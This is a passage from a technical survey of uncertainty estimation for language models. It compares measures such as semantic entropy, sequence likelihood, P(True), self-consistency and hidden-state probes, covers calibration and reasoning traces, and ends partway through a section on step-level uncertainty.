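Length is a source of bias, but it can also be a useful measure of uncertainty. With these example prompts and the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral and 0.721 for Llama, compared with 0.732 and 0.773 for semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues, who found that length came last under a model judge, but they used the length of one answer. That measure also came last for Llama in the tests by Janiak and colleagues, though for Mistral it still beat perplexity, at 0.693 against 0.635.

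Wrong answers seem to be longer than correct ones with some models, so length is a useful baseline. A measure that requires ten samples and an entailment model should clearly beat a word count. Refusals may explain part of the effect, since Janiak and colleagues labelled them as errors and a refusal with an explanation is longer than a one-word answer. *CHORD* (2026) instead puts abstentions such as "I don't know" in the same class as correct answers, so results are hard to compare unless researchers report how they treat refusals.

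A model judge is the best default for labelling short answers, but its labels need checking against human labels on each new task. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method. The model may give a wrong answer a high P(True) and, because of the same error, label it correct, which makes P(True) look better than it is.

### Head-to-head comparisons

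LM-Polygraph, a software framework that Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues published in 2023, lets researchers run many measures under the same conditions. Its early evaluation used ROUGE-L and BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings. Sequence likelihood ranked highly, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may have inflated its rank.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval). The models were two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, plus DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model accessed through an interface that returned only text. When models answered directly, the degree and eigenvalue scores had the best average rank across seven metrics. Sequence likelihood came next and was the best single-output score.

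The average hides large differences between models. The table gives AUROC for direct answers on TriviaQA.

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.833 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
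| Degree score | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

For the smaller Qwen model, perplexity is slightly ahead of semantic entropy. For the larger one, sequence likelihood beats every sampling-based measure in the table by at least about 0.09. The Llama results show the opposite pattern, with SelfCheckGPT ahead of perplexity by 0.17 and 0.23, so testing only one of these families would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other. Token probabilities are not always poor in the Llama family, since perplexity did much better when Cao and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Model size and the form of the answers may both contribute to the difference.

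#### Limits of the overall ranking

The seven metrics overlap. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the area under the risk-coverage curve add up to about 100 percent in every row, so the ranking counts nearly the same result twice. Three other metrics assess calibration and penalise measures whose values don't resemble probabilities. With Qwen3 1.7B on TriviaQA, perplexity ranks answers slightly better than the degree score, but its calibration error is 0.74, compared with 0.50 for the degree score. Rescaling perplexity on labelled answers could reduce that error without changing its AUROC.

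The mathematics results for direct answers are little help in judging the measures, because the small models got nearly every problem wrong. Some of the methods also appear to have been compared on different answers. For Qwen3 4B, most methods had an average accuracy under abstention of 3 to 6 percent, while P(True) had 38 percent. If about 4 percent of the answers are right, even a perfect ordering gives an average of only about 17 percent, so the answers that P(True) scored must have been right much more often.

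The overall ranking covers only the four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Ou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 separately, on direct answers, using the seven methods that need only text. On TriviaQA, these methods had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.58, with 0.573 for the degree score, so the measures that ranked first for the small models were barely better than chance for DeepSeek-V3. BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's judgment of its own answer, did much better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.81.

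#### Results with reasoning

Ou and colleagues then had the four small models write a reasoning trace before answering. The degree and eigenvalue scores again had the best average ranks. Semantic entropy rose six places, and sequence likelihood fell ten. The next table gives AUROC on the mathematics problems in this setting.

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
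| Sequence likelihood | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.703 |
| Perplexity | 0.644 | 0.601 | 0.538 | 0.614 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.609 | 0.693 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.577 | 0.828 |
| Degree score | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.670 | 0.822 |
| BSDetector | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.715 | 0.890 |

Reasoning also affected the results on trivia questions. With Qwen3 4B, it raised the AUROC of the degree score from 0.757 to 0.882 but lowered that of sequence likelihood from 0.847 to 0.654. Ou and colleagues suggest that the varying length and style of reasoning traces add noise to token-based scores, while consistency measures benefit from having more to compare across sampled traces. Good results for sequence likelihood on direct answers therefore do not justify using it on answers that follow reasoning. Five methods designed for reasoning, including four versions of CoT-UQ, ranked near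 the bottom.

### Why a coarser signal can give a better score

Grouping answers by meaning discards information, and Liang and colleagues argue that this limits what semantic entropy can detect. A model converts its hidden state into token probabilities, which determine how likely each string is, and an outside rule then groups the strings by meaning. Each stage is a function of the one before, so it cannot add information about the model's state. The conversion to probabilities discards the overall scale of the hidden state, and the grouping discards wording. If a right answer and a wrong one come from hidden states that lead to the same distribution over meanings, no score computed from that distribution can separate them.

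To find out how much this matters, they trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. The first classifier used features based on the meanings of the main answer and 20 samples. The others added the main answer's token probabilities, then its hidden states, and finally the separate contributions that parts of the network make to those states. The table shows AUROC for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. PopQA contains open factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions.

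| Features | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama | MMLU, Qwen | MMLU, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| Adding token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.803 | 0.773 |
| Adding hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.807 | 0.774 |
| Adding network parts | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 0.807 | 0.775 |

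The extra features helped in most cases, as expected from the argument, but the total gain was never more than 0.043. With Qwen on the open questions, hidden states helped most on confident errors. Every classifier received the meanings of the 20 samples as input, so the experiment doesn't show how well token probabilities or hidden states would do alone.

A measure that uses less information can still work better, because most measures are fixed formulas that can't be trained to ignore irrelevant differences. For example, a string contains all the information in its meaning, but entropy over strings also counts differences in wording. Liang and colleagues found that variation in phrasing within one meaning was only weakly related to correctness, so grouping answers by meaning removes mostly noise. A trained classifier can learn to ignore this noise, but it needs labelled answers.

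Sampling also helps in practice because the token probabilities of one output cover only one path through the model's distribution over strings, while the ordering of information applies to the full distribution. If the model chose "The" as its first word, the later probabilities may not show that it would often have written "Sydney", but repeated sampling finds such alternatives. The information argument is therefore a good reason for developing trained measures based on hidden states, but not for choosing perplexity over semantic entropy.

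### Errors that every sample repeats

Answer spread cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all match it in meaning. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer of the other errors than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

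Ou and colleagues also found that larger models tend to have lower uncertainty, which they see as a sign of better calibration. Lower spread is good if the answers are right, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. If these consistent errors persist while others disappear, they make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and answer spread becomes less useful for finding errors.

Tan and colleagues then compared detection methods on two sets of questions with equal numbers of errors, one with only consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. The table gives the range of AUROC across two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The probes were trained on labelled answers from the same dataset.

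| Method | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on two models | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy fails on consistent errors almost by definition, because they are selected for having sampled answers that don't vary in meaning. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, because some correct answers vary and so look less certain than the consistent errors. The weak results for token probabilities and P(True) are more informative, since the definition does not guarantee them. Even the probe did worse on consistent errors, and its AUROC fell further, to between 0.69 and 0.79, when its training questions came from the other dataset.

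A second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error, only 9.6 percent led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. The two-model method gives the first model's answer to a second model, trains a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combines the two probe scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

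Labelled answers determine the weight λ. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B to science questions, the first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and using the 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead raised it to 0.879. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe reached 0.874 by itself, so most of that improvement came from having a stronger model check the answer.

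The method requires access to the hidden states of both models. If only their text is available, one can ask a second model the same question and compare the answers, which needs no training. Checking an answer against a reliable document can also catch errors that both models share, such as a misconception common in their training data.

### Questions with several right answers

The opposite failure occurs when answers vary but are all correct. If a user asks for the name of a continent and a model names each of the seven equally often, the semantic entropy is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, far more than the 0.80 nats in the Canberra example. This variation helps explain why the measures performed close to random on Tomov and colleagues' ambiguous questions.

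Incomplete reference answers can make an uncertainty measure look better than it is. If a question has several good answers but the reference lists only "Asia", a strict rule will mark "Africa" wrong, and the high entropy will seem to have predicted an error. Such questions increase both the spread of answers and the number of correct answers marked wrong, which is a shared bias of the kind that Santilli and colleagues describe. A fair test needs references that list every acceptable answer, or a judge told to accept alternatives.

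Programs are an extreme case, because many different programs can solve the same problem. Ou and colleagues ran unit tests to decide whether each program worked. For direct answers, the degree score had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.48 with the two Qwen models, and 0.41 with DeepSeek-V3. Methods that ask the model to judge its own answer did better with Qwen. P(True) reached 0.70 with the smaller model, and BSDetector 0.76 with the larger. With Llama 3.2 1B, P(True) was worse than chance at 0.36, so this approach depends on a model that can judge its own answers. The benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and the reported margins of error are about 0.03 to 0.05.

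When a question has several acceptable answers, scoring each answer separately makes more sense than measuring how much the answers differ. When the question is unclear, asking the user a follow-up question is better than any score. Entropy can be high in either case, and also when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, so a system has to check the question separately before choosing between these approaches.

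### Choosing a measure

The table suggests which measures to try first, but no measure works best for every model, so the final choice should depend on a test with the model and questions in use. A few hundred answers with hand-checked labels are enough to reveal large differences between measures, but not small ones. The test should always include answer length, and also sequence likelihood if token probabilities are available, because both take almost no extra computation. If the system will abstain above a certain uncertainty score, a separate set of questions is needed to set that threshold.

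| Error or situation of most concern | Measure to try first | Access needed | Extra cost | Suitable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, with little computation to spare | Sequence likelihood of the greedy answer | Token probabilities | Almost none | Short and factual, without reasoning |
| Guesses that change between samples | Degree score or discrete semantic entropy | Text | About ten more answers and their comparison | A phrase or sentence |
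| Poor translations or summaries | CoCoA | Text and token probabilities | About ten more answers and their comparison | Several sentences |
| One false claim in a long text | Claim-conditioned probability | Likely alternatives to each token | Many entailment checks | Paragraphs |
| One false claim, with no token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT | Text | Four or more further samples and a check of each sentence | Paragraphs |
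| Consistent errors | Agreement with a second model | Text from both models | At least one answer from the second model | Short and factual |
| Consistent errors, with labelled answers available | Probes on two models | Hidden states of both models | Training, then one pass through the second model | Short and factual |
| Several acceptable answers | P(True) for each answer | Probability of one token | One short request per answer | Any length the model can judge reliably |
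| Unclear question | A follow-up question to the user | Text | One more exchange | Any |

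## Measuring uncertainty in an answer that follows reasoning

Sequence likelihood is a sensible first choice for a short, direct answer. When the answer follows a reasoning trace, however, sequence likelihood measures only how likely the answer is given that one trace. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right can treat the trace as a means of reaching it, without measuring how uncertain the reasoning itself is.

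### One trace and all possible traces

Suppose a model reads a question x, writes a trace r and then gives an answer a. The relevant probability is that of reaching the answer by any trace. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, write it as a sum over every possible trace:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) p(a | x, r)

The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning traces the model could write. Each trace contributes the probability of the answer after that trace, p(a | x, r), weighted by how likely the model is to write the trace. The token probabilities of one output give p(a | x, r) for only one trace. No one can compute the whole sum, because even a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰⁰ traces of 100 tokens. The joint probability of a trace and its answer can't replace the sum, because it covers only one exact wording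 of one line of reasoning and shrinks as the trace gets longer.

For example, six of ten traces might end at answer A and four at answer B, with the model giving each trace's answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. After any one trace, the entropy of the answer is 0.056 nats. Averaged over the ten traces, A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.598, and B has 0.402. The entropy of that distribution is about 0.67 nats, twelve times as much. A user who got a trace ending at B would see a probability of 99 percent for an answer that the model reaches in about 40 percent of attempts.

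Mutual information is the average drop in the answer's entropy when one learns which trace the model wrote. Rearranging that definition gives

H(a | x) = E_r[H(a | x, r)] + I(a; r | x)

The first term on the right is the average entropy given a trace, 0.056 nats in the example. The second is the mutual information between trace and answer, about 0.62 nats. Mutual information is never negative, so the entropy measured after a trace is, on average, correct or too low. The formula has the same form as the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with traces in place of parameter settings. But all the traces come from one fixed model, so this mutual information reflects randomness in sampling the trace, not uncertainty about the model's parameters.

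A single trace misses more of the uncertainty in the answer when the answer depends more on which trace was sampled. If every trace leads to the same answer, the mutual information between trace and answer is zero and a single trace misses none of it. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) uses a similar quantity, the mutual information between the trace and the correct answer, to measure how useful reasoning is. The entropy that remains after a trace is a poor indicator of errors. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) estimated answer entropy at several points in each trace and found that it was low by the end whether the final answer was right or wrong.

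### Self-consistency

The usual remedy is to sample several traces and compare their answers. Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 as a way to improve accuracy by taking a majority vote. The size of the majority also serves as a confidence value. For K traces with answers a₁ to a_K, of which â is the most common,

self-consistency = (1/K) × (number of traces with aₖ = â)

Each sampled answer is a random draw from p(a | x), so the share of sampled traces that reach a given answer estimates the full sum without token probabilities. In the example, this share is 0.6. Final answers to mathematics problems are usually numbers or short expressions, so simple matching rules can often replace an entailment model.

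The estimate is imprecise with few traces. If the true probability is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten traces and 0.08 with 40. Entropy computed from the shares is biased downward, as it is for direct answers. This bias remains even with the 16 sampled continuations that *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) uses.

Traces can be long, so each extra sample takes much more computation than it would for a direct answer. In tests in *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), traces averaged about 1,800 tokens on school mathematics and 6,400 on olympiad problems, so eight traces for one olympiad problem would take about 51,000 tokens. The delay grows more slowly than the number of tokens because a server can generate the traces in parallel. The table gives Qwen3-8B's delay relative to generating one trace, and the average AUROC over five mathematics benchmarks and six models.

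| Traces | Relative delay | AUROC of self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.765 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.855 |
| 8 | 2.39 | 0.878 |

Self-consistency describes the majority answer, but a user may have been shown the answer from a single trace. In the example, if the system shows B, the share of traces agreeing with it is 0.4, while the majority share is 0.6. When Yu and colleagues predicted whether the first trace's answer was correct, the majority share did slightly better (AUROC 0.878) than the share of traces agreeing with that answer (0.867).

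Sampling several traces helps only if the measure compares their answers. Averaging −ln p(aₖ | x, rₖ), which scores each answer after its own trace, gives an expected value of 0.056 nats in the example. This average estimates only the first term of the identity and leaves out the mutual information. Averaging stated confidence can have a similar fault. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the model's stated confidence over the traces that reached the majority answer. If the model stated 95 percent confidence in all six traces ending at A, the average would be 95 percent, and the four traces ending at B would not lower it.

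### Which measures get worse after reasoning

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested these effects on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with and without an instruction to reason first, and sampled ten outputs for the measures that need several. The table shows how well each measure ranked the answers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with and without reasoning. A random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

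| Measure | Pet breeds | General knowledge (OK-VQA) | Exam questions (MMMU-Pro) | Mathematics (MathVista) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood of the answer | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.432 → 0.219 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.735 → 0.205 | 0.510 → 0.174 | 0.479 → 0.376 | 0.413 → 0.171 |
| Average of ten answers' negative log-likelihoods | 0.645 → 0.185 | 0.515 → 0.322 | 0.447 → 0.315 | 0.440 → 0.279 |
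| Model's judgment of its answer | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.473 → 0.557 |
| Self-consistency | 0.525 → 0.264 | 0.436 → 0.478 | 0.107 → 0.434 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Every measure based on answer tokens, including the average over ten outputs, got worse on every dataset. This happened even where reasoning raised accuracy, from 38 to 46 percent on the exam questions and from 64 to 70 percent on mathematics.

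Welch and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is robust to reasoning and often improves. This holds for three of the datasets, but on pet breeds, where reasoning contributes little, self-consistency's score fell for all four models. It was also not always the best measure after reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, it improved from 0.225 to 0.346, but sequence likelihood scored 0.394.

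The model's judgment of its own answer, a measure closely related to P(True), gave mixed results. Its score improved on mathematics with the 8-billion-parameter model in the table. But when the comparison was with a version of the same model trained to reason, its score fell on all four datasets, including from 0.473 to 0.291 on mathematics. On those mathematics questions, self-consistency rose from 0.345 to 0.767, while mean token entropy fell to −0.056, slightly worse than discarding answers at random.

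#### Why the answer becomes predictable

The proposed cause, which Welch and colleagues call implicit answer conditioning, is that the model reaches a conclusion in its trace before writing its answer. The answer's tokens are then easy to predict from the trace, whether or not the conclusion is right. On MathVista, the probability of the eventual answer rose at almost the same rate during traces that ended correctly and traces that ended in an error. Trace length does not explain the rise, since longer traces were associated with lower confidence.

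A masking experiment tested the explanation more directly. The researchers took 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the trace mentioned the final answer, replaced each mention with a mask, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score of sequence likelihood rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On mathematics, masking the answer raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 for direct answers. Explicit mentions therefore seem to cause most of the drop in the score on the general-knowledge questions, but not in mathematics, where a calculation can determine the result without stating it.

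The results probably apply to text models too, since Ou and colleagues also found that reasoning favoured consistency measures over sequence likelihood. *CoT-UQ* reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.59 for simple answer-token scores after reasoning, across two Llama models and five text datasets.

### Whether the shares are calibrated

If 60 percent of sampled reasoning traces reach the same answer, 0.6 is a reasonable estimate of how often the model gives that answer, but not necessarily of how often answers with that level of agreement are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of when the two rates should match. It groups outputs that have the same meaning, takes the most probable group as the model's prediction, and uses that group's total probability as the model's confidence.

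The theory starts from the loss used in pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict ordinary text. This loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct text. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some set of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in its top group by 0.6/0.7, and of every other string by 0.4/0.3, would change the average loss by

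−0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.023 nats

A simple adjustment would therefore have improved the model. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, based only on the model's confidence, can lower the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings, because that distribution determines which way to shift the probabilities of its opening words. They fully prove the link between calibration and loss, but prove only weaker versions of the later steps.

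A base model, which has had only pretraining, should be calibrated when it answers directly, because it can anticipate whether it will say "Paris" in some form. When the model reasons through a hard mathematics problem, it usually can't anticipate its answer before it starts, so this argument doesn't apply. The argument also doesn't apply after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of minimising the pretraining loss. Calibration can fail in both cases under the theory, but it doesn't have to.

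#### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two mathematics datasets and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 outputs per question at a temperature of 1. Base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly every test when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

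A closer comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were significantly better calibrated than a version that also had direct preference optimisation. That method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it is often grouped with reinforcement learning although it has no trial-and-error stage. The other comparisons were between released models, whose training differs in several ways. There is good evidence that training on preferences or rewards can damage calibration, but these tests do not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

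Reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics, but not always overconfident. Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the traces did not reach it. The confidence of 0.6 for answer A in the earlier example would be much too low if such answers were almost always right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems.

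Welch and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since reasoning lowered the calibration error of self-consistency in all 16 of their combinations of model and dataset. But their models were all instruction-tuned. Such models are often overconfident to begin with, and varied traces may spread their answers enough to reduce the problem. The extra spread would not help a base model that is already calibrated. In either case, the share of traces that agree on an answer needs checking against labelled answers before a system shows it to users as a percentage.

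Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. They trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a school mathematics question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Calibration was better where the module predicted this distribution well. A developer could use this training to anticipate poor calibration without needing a set of correct answers. The study covered only four datasets, and the researchers do not expect the same calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where pretraining text is often wrong.

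### Cheaper estimates from one trace

Because self-consistency needs several full traces, some researchers have tried to get a better score from one.

#### Weighting keywords and following attention

*CoT-UQ* uses probabilities from the trace as well as the answer. The model writes numbered steps, picks out keywords from each, and rates every keyword from 1 to 10 for its importance to the answer. The confidence is the average keyword probability p, weighted by importance t:

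confidence = Σ t p / Σ t

If three keywords have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99 and ratings of 10, 8 and 2, the confidence is their weighted average, 0.75. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the probability of the answer's least likely token with this kind of average raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.70 on one set of multi-step factual questions, and from 0.55 to 0.63 on school mathematics. These gains are real, but the baseline was very weak. The score measures only how predictable one trace was, not what answers other traces would reach, which may be why it ranked low in the comparison by Ou and colleagues.

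The attention-chain method, UQAC, is meant to approximate the sum over traces. Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Starting from the answer, the method finds up to three trace tokens that receive the most attention, then repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no more. It keeps at most ten of these tokens as the chain. It then replaces one token at a time with any alternative that had a probability above 0.01, which gives about seven versions of the chain on average. Finally, it adds up the joint probabilities of each version and the answer.

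Li and colleagues tested it on nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROC, followed by expected calibration error, for which lower is better.

| Score | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability after one trace | 0.607 / 0.484 | 0.739 / 0.437 | 0.661 / 0.381 |
| Attention chain | 0.613 / 0.336 | 0.695 / 0.258 | 0.667 / 0.242 |
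| Self-consistency, five traces | 0.664 / 0.289 | 0.795 / 0.158 | 0.795 / 0.316 |

The attention chain had a much lower calibration error than the plain answer probability, but it hardly changed how well answers were ranked on two datasets and made the ranking worse on the third. Self-consistency ranked answers better on all three. The versions of the chain differ by only one token, so they leave out any trace that took another approach and reached B.

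The calibration gain is also hard to interpret, because the test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers by design. A method that gives every answer a confidence near 1 has a calibration error of about 0.5 on such a set. If the same model were right 90 percent of the time in ordinary use, the method's error would be about 0.1. The test therefore favours methods that produce lower confidence values.

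#### Asking for the answer again

Trace-conditioned answer consistency (TrAC) has the model answer a second time from the same finished trace. It adds the fixed cue "The final answer is" after the trace and lets the model write at most 16 tokens by greedy decoding. For example, a trace might correctly solve 3(x − 2) = 24 and find that x is 10, but the model might then copy the intermediate value 8 as its answer. If the second answer is 10, the mismatch is a warning that the first answer may be wrong.

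In tests by Yu and colleagues, the two answers matched for 87.6 percent of correct traces and 24.7 percent of incorrect ones. If a model is right on 70 percent of questions, these rates imply that about 89 percent of matching answers and 28 percent of non-matching answers are correct.

The match alone had an AUROC of 0.751. Adding the probabilities of the repeated answer's tokens raised this to 0.834, and adding a summary of token uncertainty along the original trace raised it to 0.894. Self-consistency with eight traces scored 0.878, which is 0.016 below the full method. The full method took 2 percent longer than generating one trace. Its lead was largest on school mathematics, but self-consistency scored slightly higher on two of the five benchmarks.

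The comparison is not entirely even, because TrAC combines its signals using a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong, while self-consistency needs no labels. Labels alone don't seem to explain the result, because a classifier trained on the votes of eight traces and several token-probability features scored 0.871, below plain self-consistency. TrAC also needs token probabilities and an interface that can continue from a finished trace, which rules out many commercial models.

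Asking again after one trace and comparing answers across traces detect different problems. In the example with answers A and B, each trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.99, so asking again would nearly always repeat that answer and miss the disagreement between traces. Asking again helps when one trace does not firmly support its answer, even if other traces agree. All eight traces agreed in 7,485 cases, and 243 of those answers were wrong. Self-consistency cannot rank these cases because their votes are all unanimous, but the signals from the repeated answer had an AUROC of 0.839. Combining TrAC with the votes of eight traces raised the overall AUROC to 0.916.

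These results are for mathematics. Yu and colleagues tested the repeated-answer signals, without the summary of the trace, on graduate-level science questions and date puzzles. The signals had an average AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.791 for self-consistency, which scored higher in all five combinations of model and task. Self-consistency is therefore the better choice outside mathematics when it is feasible to sample several traces.

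## Deciding what uncertainty in a reasoning step means

The measures in the previous section treat the reasoning trace only as a means of reaching the answer. Someone who marks a student's working or reviews a legal argument also needs the steps to be sound, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that between 50 and 69 percent of correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters came with reasoning below the paper's quality threshold. Measuring uncertainty step by step might help find such flaws, but "step uncertainty" can refer to at least five quantities, which can give conflicting results even on simple arithmetic.

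### Ten traces that reach 408

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 in ten sampled traces, and all ten give the correct answer, 408.

| Traces | First step | Second step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 × 20 = 340 | 17 × 4 = 68 | 340 + 68 = 408 |
| 4 | 17 × 25 = 425 | none | 425 − 17 = 408 |
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 330 | 17 × 4 = 78 | 330 + 78 = 408 |

The last trace uses the same method as the first five but contains two mistakes. One product is 10 too low and the other is 10 too high, so they cancel.

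The entropy of the answers is 0. The two methods have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of about 0.67 nats. The three versions of the step contents have shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives about 0.94 nats.

None of these numbers identifies the invalid trace. If we replaced it with a valid trace that computes 240 + 168, the entropy over contents would still be 0.94 nats, even though every trace would now be valid. The entropy over methods would rise from 0.67 to 0.94 nats, because the new trace uses a third method. If all ten traces had computed 330 + 78, all of these entropies would be zero.

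An identity for joint entropy shows where the problem lies. For a question x, a trace r and an answer a,

H(r, a | x) = H(a | x) + H(r | a, x)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the answers, and the second is the entropy that remains in the trace once the answer is known. If r stands for the contents of the steps, the first term is 0 in the example and the second is 0.94 nats, so all the joint entropy comes from different ways of reaching the same answer.

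The second term mixes harmless variety with error. Let v record whether a trace is valid. Since the contents of a trace determine whether it is valid, the term splits again:

H(r | a, x) = H(v | a, x) + H(r | v, a, x)

In the example, the entropy of 0.943 nats splits into 0.325 for the difference between valid and invalid traces and 0.618 for the choice between the two valid versions. Computing this split requires marking each trace as valid or invalid first. Even with the traces marked, the 0.325 would be the same if nine were invalid and one valid.

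*Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a method for measuring the uncertainty of a reasoning trace and its answer as a pair. Any such method still needs a rule for deciding which pairs are valid.

### Five quantities with one name

#### Spread over the next words

The simplest quantity is the entropy of the next token. *ETR* (2026) computes it at the end of each step:

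Hᵢ = H(next token | x, s₁, …, sᵢ)

where s₁ to sᵢ are the steps so far. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GUT*, instead score every token within a step and average the scores over short windows. One version keeps only the windows with the highest scores, because an average over the whole step can hide a local doubt.

If the model's token probabilities match the shares in the example, it writes "20" after "17 ×" with probability 0.6 and "25" with probability 0.4. The entropy there is 0.67 nats, all from a harmless choice of method. After "17 × 20 =", where the error occurs, the model writes "340" with probability 5/6 and "330" with probability 1/6, so the entropy is only 0.45 nats. The entropy is the same whether a trace continues with 340 or 330, because it is calculated from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not from the token drawn.

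*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes the same point more generally. High entropy can mean useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can mean a sound conclusion or an early commitment to a wrong one.

#### Stability when resampled

A step is stable if the model tends to write it again from the same starting point. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, test this with prefix resampling. They keep the question and all the steps before sᵢ, sample ten continuations, and count how many are consistent with sᵢ:

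stability(sᵢ) = consistent continuations / all continuations

A step's stability depends on what "consistent" means. If we treat the ten traces as ten resamples of the first step, "17 × 20 = 340" has a stability of 0.5 when a consistent continuation must repeat the step, and 0.9 when it only has to avoid contradicting it. The difference comes from the four traces that start with 17 × 25, which neither repeat nor contradict the step.

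#### Chance of being valid

The chance that a step is valid is a forecast, like confidence in an answer. Validity usually means that the step follows from its premises, the earlier statements it relies on, so we can write the quantity as

P(sᵢ is valid | sᵢ, premises of sᵢ)

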